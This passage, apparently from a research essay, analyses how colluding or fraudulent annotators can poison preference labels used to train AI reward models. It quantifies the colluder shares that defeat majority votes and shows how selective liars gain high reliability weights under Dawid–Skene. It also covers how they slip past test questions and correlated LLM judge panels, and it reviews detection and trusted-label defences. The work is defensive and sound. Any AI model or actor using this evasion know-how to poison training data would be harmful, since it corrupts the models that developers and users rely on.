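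Dawid–Skene can treat such differences of taste as differences in reliability. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the longer response, 30% always prefer the shorter, and a set of comparisons differs only in length. With random panels of three, a plain majority picks the longer response 78% of the time. Judged by agreement with these majorities, annotators who prefer longer responses appear 91% accurate, and those who prefer shorter ones appear 51% accurate. After one round, one vote for the longer response outweighs two for the shorter. After a few more rounds, the minority's weights turn negative and the longer response wins every time, even on panels where all three annotators preferred the shorter one.

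How serious this is depends on the annotators' role. In one role Coyne describes, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The right answer is then the one the designers would have given, and Dawid–Skene is a reasonable way to estimate it. Coyne argues that when annotators are supposed to represent a community's views, the share of votes is a better target than a single label, and agreement between annotators is the wrong test of quality. On that view, reducing someone's weight for disagreeing would be hard to justify, and harder still if the annotators have authority to decide how the system behaves.

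Defenders of these models can reply that the latent truth can be the answer most of the workforce would give if everyone labelled the comparison, rather than a fact about quality. Liu and Wang similarly define their target as the voting score in an ideal world where all workers label all items, and liken the task to polling voters before an election. Huang and colleagues also describe their latent preference as a statistical summary, not one objectively correct answer. On this reading, an annotator's accuracy is the chance of siding with that majority, and the result in the length example is correct because most people do prefer the longer response. The plain majority of three got this wrong 22% of the time.

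The reply justifies the label, but not the probability attached to it. As votes accumulate, the probability Dawid–Skene gives to the response most people prefer approaches 1, even if the split is 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry reward model needs the split itself. A 60% share corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and a 98% probability to 3.9. Training on hard majority labels has a similar effect. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings gave an average score gap of 1.57 to pairs with a clear shared preference, 1.22 to pairs on which preferences diverged, and 0.86 to pairs that most annotators had called ties.

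The developer could train on the share of votes for each response, but then every false vote affects the result. If 95% of honest annotators prefer one response, the right score difference is 2.9. If one dishonest annotator votes against four honest ones who agree, the share falls to 80% and the difference to 1.4. A majority vote would have removed the false vote's effect. For influential comparisons on which honest people nearly all agree, the majority label is safer and misrepresents almost nobody. For contested comparisons, the share is more accurate because a majority label would hide real disagreement.

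## How large a colluding minority repeated annotation can withstand

A majority vote overrides a colluder's label only if enough honest annotators on the panel vote the other way. How often they do depends on a, the colluders' share of the pool, and p, the chance that an honest annotator picks the better response. The better response here is the one most honest annotators would pick, so p is at least 50%.

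### Where extra votes stop helping

Suppose the developer draws each annotator at random from a large pool, and colluders always vote for the worse response. A vote goes the colluders' way if a colluder casts it, or if an honest annotator picks the worse response. The chance of that is

s = a + (1 − a)(1 − p).

If s is below 50%, larger panels make fewer mistakes, and if it is above 50%, they make more. Extra votes therefore help only if

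a < 1 − 1/(2p).

The table gives this limit, followed by the chance that the colluders' answer wins when they make up 10% of the pool.

| Honest annotators who pick the better response | Limit on colluders' share | Colluders win, one vote | Colluders win, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 44% | 19.0% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 33% | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| 60% | 17% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
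| 55% | 9% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| 50% (exact tie) | 0% | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Colluders need half the pool only when honest annotators are unanimous. If honest annotators split 60–40, colluders backing the less popular answer need only a sixth of the pool. If they make up 20%, the label goes their way 52% of the time with a single vote, 53.7% with five votes and about 66% with 101, so adding annotators costs the developer more and makes the label worse.

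Below the limit, the number of votes needed still rises steeply as the comparison gets closer. By Hoeffding's bound, the error rate of r votes is at most exp(−2r(½ − s)²), so about 1.5/(½ − s)² votes are enough to keep it to 5%. With 10% colluders, that is about 16 votes at p = 90% and about 940 at p = 60%. An exact calculation lowers these to 7 and about 420. The votes needed at p = 90% are affordable for a short list of influential comparisons, but those needed at p = 60% are too expensive for even one comparison.

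The error rates above combine honest mistakes with the effect of collusion, and separating the two makes the results for near-ties look worse. At p = 90%, colluders who make up 10% of the pool add 9 percentage points to the error rate of a single vote (from 10% to 19%) but only about 4 points to that of five votes (from 0.9% to 5.1%). At p = 60%, they add 6 points to a single vote (from 40% to 46%) and about 11 points to five votes (from 32% to 42.5%), because a majority vote magnifies small leads, including those that colluders create. Five votes still produce slightly fewer total errors than one, but more of them come from collusion. Those errors all point the same way, whereas honest mistakes on different comparisons often point in different directions and partly cancel.

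No method of counting votes can raise the limit on a single comparison. If response A is better and colluders vote for B, A's expected share of the votes is (1 − a)p. If B is better and colluders vote for A, A's expected share is a + (1 − a)(1 − p). At the limit these shares are equal, so the votes can't be used to tell which response is better. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove a related result for colluders who know the right answer and can see everyone else's votes. If each response is equally likely to be better and honest annotators are equally accurate either way, their condition reduces to the same limit, a ≤ 1 − 1/(2p). When a is above this limit, the best rule is to ignore the votes.

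Their result also shows how much depends on independence, because it allows honest annotators' mistakes to be correlated in any way. Guo and Kong compare their rule with an ideal one that sees only the honest votes and knows how they are correlated. In the worst case their rule's extra error is

(1 − a)(1 − p) / (1 − 2a).

With 10% colluders, the bound on the error rate is 11% at p = 90% and 45% at p = 60%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of annotators, so a panel of fifty gets no better guarantee than a panel of ten. But if honest mistakes are independent, the developer can push the error rate at p = 90% as low as the budget allows.

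Repeated annotation can withstand a larger share of colluders when the aim is to rank a set of items. Datar and Rajkumar (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, assume that honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that colluders know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. Their method ranks items reliably as long as honest voters outnumber colluders, and they show that no method can do so once colluders are the majority. A standard ranking method did badly with even a small fixed fraction of colluders. Like Crowd-BT, though, their method ranks a fixed set of items, which preference data rarely contains.

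On typical preference data, repeated annotation can withstand a smaller colluding minority than the top rows of the table suggest. If every comparison were equally hard and all annotators were honest and equally accurate, the 56% agreement rate mentioned earlier would correspond to a p of about 67% and a limit of 26%, and the 63% rate to a p of about 75% and a limit of 34%. Real datasets mix clear comparisons with near-ties, so the limit is higher than this on the clear comparisons and close to zero on the near-ties.

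### Influential near-ties

Repeated annotation protects influential comparisons that have a clear answer but does little for near-ties. If 10% of annotators collude, extra votes reliably help only when more than 56% of honest annotators agree, and about 90% must agree for five votes to bring the error rate near 5%. When the votes on an influential comparison are close, other options are better than buying more votes.

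A developer can accept a label only if the vote is 5–0 or 4–1, and record a 3–2 vote as a tie. With 10% colluders and p = 90%, this rule cuts the chance of accepting a false label from 5.1% to 0.6%. At p = 60%, the chance falls from 42.5% to 14%, and 62% of votes end in ties. But colluders can also cause ties, and at p = 90% they raise the share of ties from 8% to 24%. If the developer drops ties from training, colluders can remove honest labels from a topic that has few of them. The developer can instead train on each tie as a 50% preference, which pulls the two scores together. This introduces a small error for a 60–40 comparison, whose correct score difference is 0.41, but a large one for a 90–10 comparison, whose correct difference is 2.2.

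The reward model can train on the vote share itself, so that if three of five annotators choose response A, the label is a 60% preference for A. In the logistic fit described earlier, a label's effect on the weights changes in proportion to its value, so one colluder on a panel of five can have at most a fifth of the effect of a full flip. Colluders lower the better response's average share by a × p, which is at most their share of the pool, however many votes the developer buys.

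On an exact tie with 10% colluders, the average vote share for their answer is 55%, a score difference of 0.20. If the developer instead trains on majority labels from many such ties, the colluders' answer wins 59% of them with five votes each (a score difference of 0.38) and 69% with 25 votes (0.82). Extra annotators make the vote share less noisy without amplifying the colluders' effect on it.

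A truncated mean discards the k highest and k lowest votes and averages the rest. It is a compromise between the vote share, which every false vote affects, and the majority label. With five votes and k = 1, a 4–1 result becomes 100% and a 3–2 result becomes 67%, so a lone colluder can't change the result when the other four agree. If honest annotators are evenly split and 10% of annotators collude, the truncated mean averages 57% in the colluders' favor, compared with 55% for the vote share and 59% for the majority label.

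Guo and Kong prove that truncation is optimal for one measure of error if k, the guessed number of colluders on the panel, is correct. The guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the error in k. They also used 100 image classifiers to test combining rules, adding adversaries that always opposed the honest majority. Plain averaging did well with few adversaries but got worse as their number grew. A majority vote held up better, largely because the classifiers were accurate, which annotators are not when a comparison is nearly tied.

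Halving a comparison's weight in training roughly halves the effect of its label, whether the label is false or honest. It also leaves the topic almost as thinly covered as before, so the next comparison on that topic will be nearly as influential. Reducing the weight makes most sense when the developer expects to collect clearer comparisons later.

A comparison is often influential because of its topic rather than the particular pair of responses, so the developer can replace the pair. For example, if annotators split evenly over two reasonable answers about a drug dose, the developer could substitute a pair in which one answer recommends a clearly dangerous dose. That pair would have high influence and a p close to 100%, so five annotators would be enough to protect its label from a colluding minority. It would teach the reward model the distinction that matters most, though it wouldn't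 settle which of the original answers people prefer.

### Who is in the pool

Random assignment weakens collusion because colluders can't choose which panels they sit on, even if they coordinate their answers. Each seat on a panel has the same chance, a, of going to a colluder, whoever holds the other seats. But a is the colluders' share of the annotators who could have received the comparison, and that pool may be much smaller than the whole workforce.

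Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 annotators collude, and 60 of the 1,000 can judge Portuguese legal questions. If the developer could draw five annotators from the whole workforce, the majority vote would be wrong about 1.4% of the time at p = 90%. If all 20 colluders are among the 60 specialists, and the developer draws only from that pool, it would be wrong about 31% of the time. The developer should therefore estimate the risk for each specialist pool separately. It also helps to recruit through several contractors and take one vote from each, because a group that works for only one contractor can then cast at most one vote per comparison. A random draw doesn't guarantee that limit.

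Letting annotators skip comparisons partly undoes random assignment. If honest annotators skip half the comparisons on a tedious topic and colluders skip none, colluders who make up 10% of the pool will cast about 18% of the votes on that topic, which is above the limit for a 60–40 comparison. Recording who skips what would show whether some people almost never skip a particular topic.

The problem is worse where annotators choose their own tasks, as they do on many crowdsourcing platforms. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, note that the number of labels per worker on such platforms typically follows Zipf's law, so a few people do most of the work. In the simplest version, the second most active worker does half as much as the first, and the third does a third as much. Among 100 workers, the top three then supply 35% of the labels. If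 those three colluded, 3% of the workforce would exceed the 33% limit for a 75–25 comparison. In simulations by Imamura and colleagues, the accuracy of majority voting fell steadily as the share of adversarial workers rose from zero to 50%.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested collusion more directly. They added artificial colluders, who answered every task and always agreed with one another, to four real sets of crowdsourced labels. As the colluders' share of all labels rose towards half, accuracy dropped significantly for majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, which also estimates task difficulty. Accuracy held up better when they divided each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that task, so that very active workers counted for less. Without colluders, this correction made little difference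 or slightly reduced accuracy on the two datasets where active workers were not less accurate than others.

That correction relies on colluders being unusually active. Someone who labelled only a few targeted comparisons would look like an occasional visitor, and dividing by a low probability would increase the weight of their votes. Central assignment, with a cap on labels per person, avoids the problem without estimating anything.

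### One person behind several accounts

Because assignment software draws accounts rather than people, one person who controls 40 of the 400 accounts in a pool has the voting power of a 10% colluding minority without recruiting anyone.

Such accounts are for sale in online groups that trade access to data-labelling platforms, most often Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as account holders in these groups. They found that people in low-wage countries buy or rent accounts registered in Europe or North America, where the pay is higher, and hide their location by routing their traffic through home internet connections there. One contact said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another, who managed a team of workers, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These numbers may be unreliable because they come from people advertising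 a service, and one seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing.

The market for accounts is large, regardless of how many sellers are genuine. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed some of the groups after reporters raised the matter. The article also cited internal documents showing that Scale AI had been fighting duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years.

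The buyers want wages, and none of this is evidence that anyone is trying to steer a model. But the trade still weakens the vote, because when one person runs three accounts, the developer pays for three opinions and gets one. The trade also lets someone who did want to steer a model buy accounts instead of persuading people.

Identity checks offer only partial protection, because someone can pass the check and then rent out the verified account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly answer when asked whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

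Closer monitoring burdens honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

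A less intrusive precaution is for the assignment software to avoid putting two accounts on the same panel if they share a device, a payment address or an internet connection. A false match then does little harm, because both people keep working. This stops linked accounts from filling several seats on one comparison, though it doesn't reduce the share of accounts that one person controls.

### Copied answers

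Annotators can also give matching wrong answers without having agreed to, most obviously by asking the same chatbot. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Futurism described similar problems in a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems between March 2023 and April 2024, where contributors submitted gibberish and AI-generated text and often still got paid. Neither report gives a rate for preference labels, where AI use is harder to detect than in written work because a choice between two responses has no telltale style.

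Suppose 10% of annotators collude to vote for the worse response, 20% copy a chatbot, and the other 70% pick the better response 75% of the time. The majority of a five-person panel will then pick the worse response 13% of the time if the chatbot picks the better one, and 45% of the time if it doesn't. Colluders can also ask the chatbot the same question and lie only when it picks the worse response. They would then lie less often, and each lie would look like an ordinary disagreement in which other annotators took the same side.

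Several saboteurs can have the same effect as a colluding group without coordinating. A contractor told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst output and sometimes chose at random. On a clear comparison between two responses, people who independently try to pick the worse one will usually cast the same vote. But they can't all push the model towards a particular company or opinion without agreeing on one.

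### Panels of language models

Developers also use language models to pick the better of two responses. An outsider can't bribe a model to collude, and extra votes from models are cheap. But models make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them provides far fewer independent judgments than votes.

A standard measure of this is the effective number of votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

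n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

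Preference comparisons gave a similar result. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. The best single model scored 95.5%, and Dawid–Skene did no better than the plain majority vote.

Kohli estimates that human panels on the sentence questions are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The estimate draws ten labels for each question at random from the pooled answers of 100 people. Labels drawn this way are independent for any given question, so the estimate falls below ten only because some questions are harder than others. The method can't detect copying between annotators or bad habits they learned from the same training, so it probably overstates the independence of a real panel supplied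 by one contractor.

Newer, more accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 safety comparisons, the models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of AI judge, including when vendors' higher-tier models did the judging.

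Combining stronger and weaker models adds independence but not always accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models and five smaller open ones, the panel's eleven votes were equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

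It is therefore reasonable to add one vote from a cheap model judge to several human votes, since a second or third model adds little. The judge should come from a different developer than the models that wrote the responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and that some judges greatly overrate models from their own provider. Colluders can predict a public model's vote, so that vote should never decide whether a comparison goes to more people.

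Average correlation will not reveal a colluding group. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. Human colluders who lie selectively would be even harder to detect. Suppose 10% of annotators lie together on 1% of comparisons, and all annotators otherwise err independently 10% of the time. The lies raise the average correlation across all pairs of annotators by less than 0.001. To find such a group, the developer has to check which annotators voted together on the influential comparisons.

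## Colluders who are rated reliable, and checks against trusted labels

The fourth premise was that the aggregation rule gives colluders no more than their share of the weight. A plain majority vote meets this premise automatically, but a vote weighted by reliability may not. The weights usually come from how often annotators agree with one another, and colluders can always agree among themselves.

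In the worked example of the Dawid–Skene model, Ana and Ben agreed on all five comparisons and Cleo dissented on two. Suppose Ana and Ben had arranged to lie on those two, so that Cleo was right on all five and they were right on only three. The votes haven't changed, so the first round of arithmetic still gives Ana and Ben a weight of 1.79 each and Cleo 0.29. Scoring all three against the true answers with the same formula would reverse the weights, giving Ana and Ben 0.29 each and Cleo 1.79.

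The mistake also affects other panels. If Ana sits with Cleo and a third annotator who has Cleo's record, her vote still outweighs their two votes combined, so a deliberately false label from her can win even though a simple majority would have rejected it.

### Why agreement cannot show which group is honest

Ten annotators might agree on everything except 20 comparisons about one company. On those, five always pick one response and the other five always pick the other. The first five may be honest and the second five lying, or the other way round. Both explanations predict the same votes, so more votes from the same ten people can't show which is true.

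If the annotators split six to four, Dawid–Skene favors the answers given by the six. The model assumes that people err independently, and six people are less likely than four to make the same 20 mistakes by chance. This reasoning fails if annotators can collude, because a pact among six people explains the votes as well as a pact among four. The model must also assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong, but this doesn't help, because all ten are right about nearly everything, whichever group lied.

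A colluder can also earn a high weight without a large group. Someone who is right 90% of the time on ordinary comparisons but lies on 2% of all comparisons is right 88% of the time overall. That gives a weight of 2.01, compared with 2.20 for an equally careful honest annotator. On a panel with two honest people who are right 60% of the time, the colluder's vote decides the label even when both correctly oppose it.

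### Tests with added adversaries

Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers who were right about 60% of the time, five experts, and up to 40 adversaries who were right about 15% of the time. One method weighted each vote by how often the worker had agreed with past results. It became less accurate than a simple majority vote when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool. Two methods that turned each worker's record into a probability kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although their results varied much more between runs as adversaries were added.

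The formulas suggest why the results differed. The weighted majority used each annotator's share of past agreement as a weight, which can't be negative, so an adversary's vote always counted in favour of the answer given. The two probabilistic methods treated a vote from someone who was usually wrong as evidence for the opposite answer. By a rough calculation that ignores differences in difficulty, the average vote in this pool is no better than a coin toss once adversaries pass about a quarter. A plain majority should fail beyond that point, but the probabilistic methods still worked. They could do so only because the adversaries lied so often, and these adversaries didn't coordinate.

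Experiments by Ueda and colleagues separate the effect of coordination from the effect of wrong answers. The team also tested spammers, who answered every task at random. The colluders' shared answer was random too, so a colluder was right as often as a spammer. Dawid–Skene and GLAD lost a lot of accuracy when annotators colluded, but they stayed accurate even as spammers' labels approached half of the total.

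Dawid–Skene can also do worse than majority voting. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) simulated 60 annotators sorting 5,000 items into three categories, with about 12 labels per item. Colluders targeted half the items. As the number of colluders grew, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50%, while the accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually. In a second version, the colluders were less accurate on the items they had not targeted. Dawid–Skene then stayed accurate until colluders made up about 20% of annotators, after which it was the least accurate method tested.

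*Attack under Disguise* (2018) reports the largest effects. Miao, Li and colleagues added malicious workers to three sets of real crowdsourced labels and counted how many of Dawid–Skene's final labels changed. The last column gives the results with 27% malicious workers.

| Question | Items | Honest labels per item | Final labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | about 8 | nearly 50% |
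| Are these two products the same? | 8,315 | 3 | no more than 30% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 1,000 | 20 | no more than 2% |

The set with 20 labels per item was by far the safest, but redundancy can't fully explain this, because the set with 8 labels did worse than the one with 3. The questions also differ in difficulty. People probably disagree more about whether a smile is genuine than about whether two descriptions refer to the same product, and a few false votes can more easily overturn a close result.

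When two malicious workers joined the 64 people judging smiles and labelled 250 images each, more than 10% of the final labels changed. In a separate test with 5% malicious workers, the model gave them high reliability ratings compared with honest workers, which contradicts the fourth premise. These are worst-case results, because Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see every honest label. The damage was smaller when the attacker could see fewer of them, which is a good reason to keep annotators' answers private. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that malicious workers do more damage when they can choose their own tasks.

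The premise therefore fails for weights based on agreement alone. A developer should count votes on influential comparisons equally unless independent evidence supports the weights.

### Estimating reliability when some annotators are corrupt

Some methods try to keep the benefits of weighting while limiting how much colluders can distort the estimates. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) starts from the relation used earlier to recover accuracy from agreement. Under that relation, two annotators' agreement rate can be used to calculate the product of their values of e (0 for guessing and 1 for always being right). The products for all pairs form a rank-one matrix, a grid in which each row is a multiple of every other row, with gaps where two annotators share no comparisons. Colluders corrupt their own rows and columns, because their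 agreement with others no longer follows the relation.

In simplified form, the method fills in the grid as follows:

1. Start with a guess at everyone's e.
2. For each annotator, take each partner in turn and divide the pair's product by the partner's current e. Every partner thus supplies one estimate of the annotator's reliability.
3. Discard up to F of the highest estimates and F of the lowest, and average the rest.
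4. Repeat until the values settle.

Suppose an annotator's true e is 0.8, three honest partners give estimates of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and a colluder gives 0.20. The plain average is 0.65. With F set to 1, the method discards 0.20 and 0.82 and gets 0.79.

The method provably recovers every honest annotator's reliability if the agreement rates are accurate, nobody is paired with more than F corrupt annotators, and the network of pairs is sufficiently connected. Specifically, for any two separate groups in the network, at least one group must have a member with 2F + 1 or more partners outside that group. When the software pairs n annotators at random, the method can tolerate a share of adversaries of roughly 1/(2 log log n). This is 26% for 1,000 annotators and 16% for ten billion, although the theorem strictly applies only as n becomes very large. Ma and Olshevsky note that an earlier method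 by Kleindessner and Awasthi can tolerate nearly half, but its guarantee requires most annotators to label most of the items.

They also added adversaries to 17 public datasets, and their method did better than the alternatives on 16 of them. On five of the larger ones, it was the only method that still worked when about half the workers were corrupt. Without added adversaries, other methods were sometimes better.

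For preference data, the main weakness is that the guarantee covers honest annotators' reliability but not the final labels. Someone who lies on 2% of comparisons barely changes the grid and gets almost the same rating as an honest annotator. The method also needs accurate agreement rates, and two preference annotators seldom label enough of the same comparisons to estimate them.

### Looking for the colluding group

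Traganitis and Giannakis try to identify which annotators are colluding. When honest annotators err independently, a few numbers per person are enough to calculate all their agreement rates (four if there are two possible answers). Colluders' agreement with one another doesn't fit that pattern. The software divides the pool in two by grouping annotators whose agreement rates it can reconstruct from one another's. It then reduces the suspect group's votes on each item to a single vote and combines it with everyone else's, so a colluding bloc of any size counts as one annotator.

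The method assumes that honest annotators do better than chance, that there are at least five of them when there are two possible answers, and that colluders can't see the honest annotators' labels. Because of the symmetry described above, it also needs outside information to decide which group is honest. The developer can assume that the larger group is honest or name one trusted annotator. In the tests, one trusted annotator was often enough to get accurate results even when most annotators were adversaries.

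No theorem guarantees that the method works, and it is weakest against the collusion that matters most here, in which colluders lie about only a small share of the items. In simulations where 30% of annotators were adversaries who also made ordinary mistakes, the software put everyone in one group when the colluders targeted few items. It found the colluders only when they lied about a larger share.

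### A guarantee that needs no ratings

Another approach avoids rating annotators altogether. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a classifier that learns from a crowd in which, say, 70% of people are always right and the rest may answer in any way, including by collusion. To be 95% sure that majority votes on 20,000 examples are all correct, a developer would need about 160 labels per example by Hoeffding's bound, and more for a larger dataset. Their algorithm needs an average number of labels per example that stays constant as the dataset grows:

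1. Train a rough classifier on a small set of examples, each labelled by many people.
2. On a much larger set, ask one random person at a time about each example. Stop as soon as a majority agrees with the rough classifier. If that never happens within a fixed number of questions, set the example aside as a probable mistake.
3. Collect many labels on the examples set aside and on a small random sample. Train a second classifier on a balanced mix of the first one's mistakes and successes.
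4. Train a third classifier on examples where the first two disagree, again with many labels each. The majority of the three classifiers makes the final prediction.

Most of the saving comes from step 2. Where the rough classifier is right, the expected number of questions is at most 2.5. The final vote removes most of the remaining errors. If each classifier has an error rate of p on the examples it trained for, the combined error rate is at most 3p² − 2p³, or at most about 0.7% for three classifiers with 5% error.

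This is a form of adaptive redundancy, because the extra labels go to examples that the current model probably gets wrong. Nobody has to label more than one example, so colluders can't build a good record and then exploit it.

But the assumptions are much too strong for most preference data, because they require that honest people never make mistakes and therefore never disagree. The guarantee also limits only the average error over all examples, so a few highly influential comparisons could all be wrong without violating it.

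Awasthi and colleagues can still find the good annotators when nobody is perfect, as long as the good ones are a majority. Suppose good annotators are wrong on at most 5% of examples and bad ones on at least 20%. Two good annotators then disagree on at most 10% of examples, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. If the software links pairs who disagree on less than 12.5%, the largest linked group contains the good annotators. Bad annotators may agree with one another perfectly, so the good ones have to outnumber them. A colluder who lies on 2% of comparisons and is otherwise accurate would count as good.

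### A few trusted labels

An expert's label on either of the two comparisons on which Ana, Ben and Cleo disagreed would have shown that Cleo was right. Semi-verified learning develops this idea by combining many untrusted labels with a few trusted ones, and it can work even when most annotators are dishonest.

Awasthi and colleagues show how a developer can catch colluders by asking an expert about some comparisons. Suppose only 30% of annotators are honest, but they are always right. A wrong answer can't get more than 70% of the votes, so any answer with more support than that must be correct. If no answer has that much support, the developer asks an expert and drops everyone who gave the wrong answer. Colluders who lie together in large numbers therefore trigger the expert check and are dropped. New annotators have to answer the expert-checked comparisons correctly before their other labels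 count.

If the honest share is α, the method needs at most 2/α trusted labels, however large the dataset. That is at most 6 labels when 30% are honest and 20 when 10% are. When about 40% are honest, a single trusted label can be enough.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow honest annotators to make some mistakes. Their method can succeed when 80% of annotators are adversaries, and the number of trusted labels it needs still doesn't grow with the dataset. It can also correct errors that honest people share. As an example of such an error, they cite a survey question in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg).

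The guarantee requires honest annotators' error rate on every item to be less than one-sixteenth of the share of annotators who are honest. If half are honest, the limit is about 3%, and if 20% are, it is 1.25%. Zeng and Shen extend the method to questions about which of two items has the higher underlying score, which is closer to preference annotation, but a similar limit applies. Few preference comparisons produce that much agreement among honest annotators.

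A developer can still use the basic idea by asking an expert to settle every split vote on an influential comparison. Suppose 10% of annotators collude, 95% of honest annotators prefer the better response, and five people vote. A plain majority gives the wrong label on 2.4% of targeted comparisons. If an expert correctly settles every vote that isn't unanimous, the label is wrong only when all five annotators choose the worse response, which happens on about 0.006% of targeted comparisons. The expert would have to review 54% of the targeted comparisons and 23% of the others.

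Trusted labels correct the comparison immediately, but identifying the liars takes longer. An honest annotator on a split panel has about a 22% chance of being on the wrong side, because at least one vote on a split panel must be wrong. With 500 influential comparisons, five votes on each and 200 annotators, the average person sits on about three split panels. Even if everyone is honest, each person has about a 1% chance of being wrong on all three, so about two of the 200 would look suspicious by bad luck. Being wrong on all three could therefore justify looking more closely at an annotator, but not dismissing them.

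Experts are less useful on near-ties. MultiPref's two experts often disagreed, so one expert's answer on a near-tie may be just another opinion.

### Hidden test questions

Developers can also mix questions with known answers into ordinary work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is difficult with preference data, because checking annotators against an expert can penalise an honest difference of taste. It proposes checking instead whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This can reveal someone who is tired or guessing, but a colluder who always favours the same company would still be consistent.

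Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also check annotators against known answers, but choose the questions more carefully. Their theory suggests that a good test question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that careful people would almost certainly agree on. They used a reward model to help select such questions from preference data. In experiments with paid annotators, these questions revealed the annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer.

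Their theory also covers paying a bonus to annotators who pass. Adding test questions brings the company closer to the result it could get if it observed effort directly, but with diminishing returns. The gap shrinks as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions, so going from 25 to 100 questions cuts it by a little over half.

Both studies model annotators who put in too little effort, and test questions catch such annotators well. Suppose annotators must answer at least nine of ten clear test questions correctly to pass. Someone who guesses passes 1% of the time, and an honest annotator with 95% accuracy passes 91% of the time. An equally careful annotator who lies on a random 1% of comparisons passes 88% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes the liar from an honest colleague.

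Chen and colleagues found something similar with real crowdsourced labels. They scored two malicious workers in each of four datasets on ten randomly chosen test questions. In two datasets the malicious workers did better than the average honest worker, scoring 87% against 80% and 91% against 79%. In the other two they did worse, at 75% against 84% and 74% against 84%. There were too few workers and questions to measure the gaps precisely, but a pass mark that excluded the malicious workers in the first two datasets would also have excluded many honest ones.

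The test works better if some of the questions cover influential topics and the developer scores each topic separately. Suppose an annotator answers 100 test questions over several months, five of them about drug doses, and always lies about doses. Their overall score will be about 90%, which an honest annotator with 95% accuracy could get by bad luck. But they will score zero out of five on doses, and the honest annotator would do that only about once in three million tries. The developer still has to guess which topics colluders might target, and a lie about anything else will go unnoticed.

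## What repeated annotation costs and what else the money could buy

The fifth premise was that the money for extra labels would not do more good elsewhere. To test it, we first need the price of a label, which varies widely.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that each pair in their preference dataset cost between $0.10 and $0.70 to annotate. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work, taking between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, quote $0.67 per label, which an earlier research team paid for Google Cloud's annotation service. *Human or Synthetic?* gives a higher range of $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, but this is an old price, calculated by dividing one project's 2022 bill for crowdworkers by the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2 to $5 per comparison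 with three annotators, or $0.67 to $1.67 per label if the price covers all three.

Short texts are much cheaper to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $0.083 per label for judging whether TikTok comments were hate speech.

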